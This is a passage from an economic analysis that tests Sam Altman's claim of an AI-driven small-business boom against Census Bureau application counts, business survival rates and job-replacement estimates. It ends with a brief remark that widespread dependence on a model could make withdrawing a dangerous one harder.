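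The steep climb during 2025 is a better candidate for an effect of AI, but its timing fits poorly. Altman told Collison that the models "got really good", especially at coding, in late 2025 and very early 2026. By then the climb was over. Applications slipped to 500,000 or below in March 2026, rose to a peak in July and had fallen 13% from that peak by October. If the new coding models had set off a wave of startups, the count should have clearly risen after they appeared, but it was lower in October 2026 than in September 2025. Astra had been out for only a few weeks, so it is too early to judge its effect.

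Duprey thinks AI is the most likely explanation for the growth in one-person businesses, though he infers this from lower costs and has no figures on who uses AI. He names economic anxiety as a second cause. Consumer confidence was very low in October while unemployment was only 4.1%, which would fit people with jobs setting up a second income in case they lose them. Some applicants may also have started a business because nobody would hire them. In that case, the rise in applications would partly result from the fear about jobs that Altman hopes it will relieve.

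### Founders who don't plan to hire

Only 34,131 of October's applicants, or 6.8%, said they planned to pay wages. The Census Bureau considers a larger group likely to hire, including corporations, restaurants and some kinds of builders and shops. That group made up 28% of applications in June.

Applications from businesses likely to hire have grown much less than other applications. Retail Insider's *U.S. Business Applications Most Likely to Hire Reach 1.72 Million* (2026) puts their number in the year to June about 31% above the 2019 level. Total applications since January 2025 have averaged 70% above 2018–19. Subtracting the likely employers from the total suggests that the other applications have almost doubled, though the periods don't match exactly.

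(Older releases can mislead here. From January 2026 the Census Bureau (2026) stopped counting internet sellers among the likely employers, so the published monthly figure fell from 179,378 in November 2025 to 149,714 in June without any comparable fall in reality.)

The Bureau projects that 27,867 of October's applications will lead to a business with employees within a year (Nordqvist, 2026, *US business applications fell faster than projected employer startups*). That is 5.6% of the total. The average since 2005 is 10.2%, according to the comparison site Finder.

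These projections can't yet show how AI is affecting hiring. They come from a statistical model, and as of the June release, the Bureau had actual counts of applicants who hired someone within a year only for applications up to December 2022, the month after ChatGPT came out. The model may be predicting too many employers if AI now lets founders do without people they would once have hired, or too few if AI helps more small firms grow.

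A low rate of hiring doesn't count against Altman's claim, because he was talking about people running small businesses, and someone who earns a good living alone has the freedom he describes. The application count doesn't show how many people do. Collison offered better evidence for Altman. He said that Stripe's customers were reaching meaningful sales thresholds far faster than ever, and that several of Stripe's own measures had turned sharply upwards around the beginning of 2026. That timing is consistent with the new models having caused the change. But Stripe's customers are firms that take payments through it, so their results reveal little about roofers, and fast growth among the successful ones doesn't show how many failed. The Next Web asks for the missing data on how many AI-built businesses last a year, how much they earn, and whether their customers keep paying.

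Many new businesses close within a few years. *Half of new US companies disappear within 5 years* (Rim, 2025) reports that 51.6% of American firms founded in March 2019 were still operating five years later. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that about a fifth of workplaces that opened in March 2013 closed within a year, and that only 29.1% of those in the information industry lasted ten years. AI could improve those odds by keeping costs down, but it could also worsen them by tempting people to start businesses that they would once have had the time and the need to think about more carefully.

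### How many firms would replace a million jobs

The following illustration uses official figures to estimate how many new firms with employees would be needed to replace one million lost jobs. The one million is hypothetical, and is about two-thirds of the shortfall in office jobs that the Burning Glass Institute estimated in November.

The answer depends heavily on how many people each surviving firm employs. *The Age of Oregon's Private Business Establishments* reports that 12,127 Oregon workplaces less than a year old had 35,729 employees in March 2025, or 2.9 each, and finds the state very similar to the country as a whole. This estimate is low because firms that survive tend to grow. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* (2018) gives a higher figure of 9.1, the average number of employees at workplaces that opened in 1994 and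 were still open a year later. Both calculations use the five-year survival rate of 51.6%.

| | 2.9 employees each | 9.1 employees each |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving firms needed | 339,000 | 110,000 |
| Firms that must start | 658,000 | 213,000 |
| Time needed if employer startups rise 10% | 20 years | 6 years |
| Time needed if employer startups double | 2 years | 8 months |

The last two rows count only firms beyond the 27,867 a month that the Census Bureau already projects, because the economy relies on those to replace the jobs it loses in normal times. Private employers shed about 7.2 million jobs and added 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2025). The illustration leaves out jobs at firms that close within five years, although those jobs support people for a while. It also treats each workplace as a firm,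 though some firms have several.

A boom on the scale Altman predicts could therefore replace a million jobs fairly quickly, but a modest rise in startups would take many years. The smaller firm size may also be more realistic. Another Bureau of Labor Statistics study shows that the number of new workplaces has risen since the 1990s, while the number of jobs they create has declined.

The calculation is different for one-person firms, because a laid-off accountant who builds a business that supports her has replaced her own job. At the same survival rate, about 1.9 million people would have to start such firms for a million to still be in business five years later. Americans now file about that many applications every four months for businesses that don't plan to pay wages. But most of those applications would have been filed anyway, and nobody knows how many lead to a full-time living.

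The cost savings also remove jobs. If a new founder no longer pays a developer, a freelance writer and an advertising agency, each of them loses a customer. They gain work overall only if AI creates enough new businesses that still want human help. Altman talked to The Rundown AI (2025) in October 2025 about "zero-person" billion-dollar companies run by AI agents. Such a company would greatly benefit its owner but do very little for people looking for work.

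### Which fears it answers

In the October interview with Cheeky Pint, Altman said that an ordinary person sees AI bringing cheaper goods and perhaps a cure for cancer, but also "no job" and no control, choice or freedom. The small-business pitch is a direct reply to that view because it is about what people can do with AI themselves. It is also more specific than most of the industry's promises. It may persuade a designer who has always wanted to work for herself, but there is little evidence on how the wider public would respond, because researchers testing optimistic messages have mostly used promises about science, health and the environment.

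The pitch is much less useful to a 22-year-old who can't get a first job. She has no savings to live on and hasn't yet learned what customers in any industry need. Altman told Collison that this knowledge was now a founder's great advantage. The pitch also doesn't address the concerns of people who object to a data centre next door or worry about what a chatbot tells their children.

The pitch doesn't address extinction or loss of control. A record year for startups could come just before a catastrophe, because the number of new businesses depends on what today's models can do for their users, while the danger depends on whether people can control stronger ones. Altman knows this. Four days before publishing his remarks about idea guys, Axios quoted him as saying that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody" and that progress on safety would set the pace of OpenAI's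 releases, The Next Web reports.

If the boom does come, it could make that promise harder to keep. OpenAI can hold back or withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September. But if millions of small firms used a model as their entire staff, withdrawing it would put many owners out of business, so OpenAI would be under great pressure to leave it running.
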